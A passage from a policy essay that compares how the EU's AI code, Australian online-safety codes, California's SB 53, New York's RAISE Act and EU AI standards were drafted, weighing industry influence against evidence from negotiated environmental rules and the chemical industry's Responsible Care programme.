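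The Australian regulator can also compel firms to answer questions, which many code drafters cannot do. It sent legal notices about child abuse material to Microsoft, Skype, Apple, Meta, WhatsApp, Snap and Omegle. Snap said it took four minutes to respond to a report, and Microsoft said it took up to 19 days when Skype or Teams needed a review, according to iTnews' *Platforms “doing shockingly little” to detect abuse material says eSafety Commissioner*. A regulator with this power can get at least some of the firms' knowledge without inviting them to help draft the rules.

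Australia still lets industry associations draft codes. They wrote the next set, on pornography and other material unsuitable for children, and eSafety again asked for stronger commitments before accepting some of them. The messaging code in that set took effect on 9 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Relevant Electronic Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)*.

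### Two laws on catastrophic risk

Known abuse images have little in common with the risks in the AI code, which have no database of verified examples. Two American state laws are closer in subject to the code. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) passed the legislature in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

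| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act after the amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage | Largely as in California |
| How it happens | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; escape from control | Such a weapon; a serious crime by a model without meaningful human intervention | Largely as in California |
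| Testing | As described in the developer's own framework | As described in the developer's own protocol | As described in the developer's own framework |
| Release | No general ban on risky releases | Forbidden if it creates an unreasonable risk of such harm | No general ban on risky releases |
| Reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours |
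| Highest fine | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, tests for them and uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outsiders were involved. It must also send state officials summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally.

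Neither law covers discrimination, and neither specifies how a developer must test for a biological risk or how good the test must be. The two legislatures therefore listed catastrophes and left the testing methods to the firms, roughly as the AI code does. California's law defines catastrophic harm more exactly, but an engineer can't work out from a threshold of 50 deaths which quiz score should cause alarm.

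The jointly drafted AI code is stricter on testing than California's law. It normally requires outside evaluators for every systemic risk and sets a standard of rigour for each evaluation, while a developer in California could state that it had used no outside evaluators and still comply. California is stricter on disclosure. It requires a developer to publish its framework and fines the developer for breaking it, whereas most of the detail under the AI code goes to the AI Office in confidence.

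Companies took part in the debate that led California to choose a transparency law, SB 53. In 2024 the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required reasonable care against catastrophic harm, a way to shut a model down and yearly outside audits. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then sought advice from a group of experts, who emphasised transparency in their June 2025 report. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped them before the final vote. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed the EU's code as complying with the state's requirements. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September.

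In New York, the release ban and the larger fines were dropped from the bill between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature, while technology companies and investors were campaigning against it. As with the EU's drafts, the timing is consistent with industry influence but doesn't prove it, and Governor Hochul may have wanted one set of rules in both states. But the companies had to persuade only one person, late in the process and mostly in private. Public hearings and recorded votes provide little scrutiny of important changes negotiated after the vote.

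The omission of discrimination from both laws is weaker evidence than it looks, because American states usually deal with different harms in different statutes. Colorado had already passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024. A legislator who left bias out of a bill on catastrophic risk may have thought it belonged in another bill. The EU's chairs had less freedom to leave it out, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk already included harm to fundamental rights.

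The state laws and the AI code all take the idea of a safety framework from documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published by May 2024. A legislature that copies companies' policies gives those companies influence over the text even if it never meets them. The two laws are good evidence that joint drafting isn't *necessary* for this kind of rule, but they don't show what the companies' presence in Brussels added to the code.

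### Where companies have most of the seats

If the firms' presence affects what gets measured, the effect should be strongest in the bodies that write Europe's technical standards. The AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, to meet goals like accuracy and risk management. JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is turning these goals into detailed standards. A company that follows the standards will be presumed to conform with the requirements they cover, a benefit that signatories of the AI code don't get.

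The committee doesn't publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, from January 2025, compiled one mainly by searching LinkedIn for people who claimed to take part or whom others described as members:

| Background | People identified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
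| Others | 29 | 20% |
| Total | 143 | 100% |

Corporations and consultancies account for 78 of the 143 listed members, or 55%. The European Commission put the full membership at more than 200, so at least 57 people are missing from the list. Assuming 200 members, the share would be 39% if none of the missing people worked for a company or consultancy, and 68% if all of them did. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias in who is listed, but consultants have more reason than most to advertise such work on LinkedIn, so they may be overrepresented. The Commission itself acknowledged, however, that industry holds the majority.

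The number of seats understates the largest companies' advantage. A company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. An anonymous expert described seeing people from seven countries make the same point before realising they all had the same manager. An officer on one national committee said that at most five people write the standards. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, adds that drafting often starts from an empty page, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first draft. The companies' safety frameworks gave them a similar head start with the AI code.

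The standards tend to specify processes more than outcomes. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said this makes outcomes harder to enforce. In an example from Shrishak, a standard might require a company to take a certain number of steps to detect and correct bias in a dataset, and the company could complete every step and still sell a system that discriminates.

Bias is on the committee's agenda, even though companies hold more seats there than they did among the AI code's chairs. The AI Act lists fundamental rights among the goals for high-risk systems, and the Commission asked for expertise on them in its request to the committee. The public authority had thus fixed the subjects before the companies began to write, whereas the AI code's chairs could decide which risks belonged on the mandatory list, and discrimination became an optional risk. This suggests that firms influence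 the choice of risks mainly when that choice is still open during drafting.

The public side has also won arguments inside the committee. Large technology companies wanted to adopt an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. The standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, so a firm could have weighed people's rights against its own profit. Other experts objected, and the committee agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where EU law required. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that the delay was deliberate.

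### What a handful of cases can settle

The texts compared so far differ in subject and date as well as in who wrote them:

| Text | Who wrote it | Who chose the harms | Numerical target for the quality of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI code | Independent experts, with privileged access for providers | The experts, within the AI Act's definition | None |
| Australian standards | The regulator, building on industry drafts | The regulator, within the Online Safety Act | None |
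| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State legislatures and governors, after lobbying | The legislatures | None |
| EU standards for high-risk AI | Committees in which industry has the most members | EU lawmakers and the Commission | Still unsettled when Corporate Europe Observatory reported |

The table contains several counterexamples to the claim that only joint drafting leaves out targets for test quality, and one is enough to refute it. The table can't separate the two remaining explanations, immature methods and lobbying, because both are present in every row. Four rows also can't show how large an effect joint drafting has. Estimating that would require many rules on similar subjects, with the choice to negotiate each one made more or less at random, and no government chooses that way. The Australian pair comes closest, and there the regulator's text mainly changed which services had to look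 for abuse material and did much less to specify how well they had to look.

### Larger samples from older industries

Researchers have larger samples for American environmental rules. In negotiated rulemaking, a federal agency brings together firms, campaign groups and other affected parties to try to agree on a binding rule before the agency formally proposes it. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) examined the 35 negotiated rules that agencies had completed by the end of 1996. The Environmental Protection Agency's negotiated rules took about three years, not much less than its ordinary rules. Opponents challenged six of its twelve negotiated rules in court, compared with about a quarter of its significant rules overall. Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped to develop the procedure, replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000) that the negotiated rules had taken roughly a third less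 time when counted properly, and that the lawsuits were mostly minor.

*Regulatory Negotiation versus Conventional Rule Making* (Langbein and Kerwin, 2000) draws on interviews with 101 participants in eight negotiated EPA rules and 51 participants in six conventional ones. The negotiators were more satisfied with the process and the final rule, and they reported learning more. This supports the argument that including firms in the drafting improves the flow of information. But people who have spent months on a compromise may be inclined to favor it, and the EPA chose subjects that it thought suitable for negotiation. Both studies measured speed, lawsuits or opinions, so they offer little evidence on whether negotiated rules contained easier obligations.

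The evidence from the chemical industry is about firms' conduct. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, Canada's association of chemical producers created Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental practices. The American trade association adopted the programme in 1988 and required its members to take part. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) followed about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They compared the toxic pollution each plant released with the amount expected for its size and type of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The programme had no explicit penalties at the time, and King and Lenox concluded that this let poor performers join and hide behind its reputation.

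Responsible Care was self-regulation, without the legal backing of the AI code, so the result can't simply be applied to the code. A later study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), also complicates that result. It used data on almost 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2005 and estimated that taking part in Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of an accident by about two-thirds.

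Members did worse on toxic emissions, even though the government published figures for each plant every year. They seem to have done better on serious accidents, which are so rare that it takes years of data to tell whether a plant is safe or has just been lucky. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if firms worked only on what outsiders count. One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from toxic emissions.
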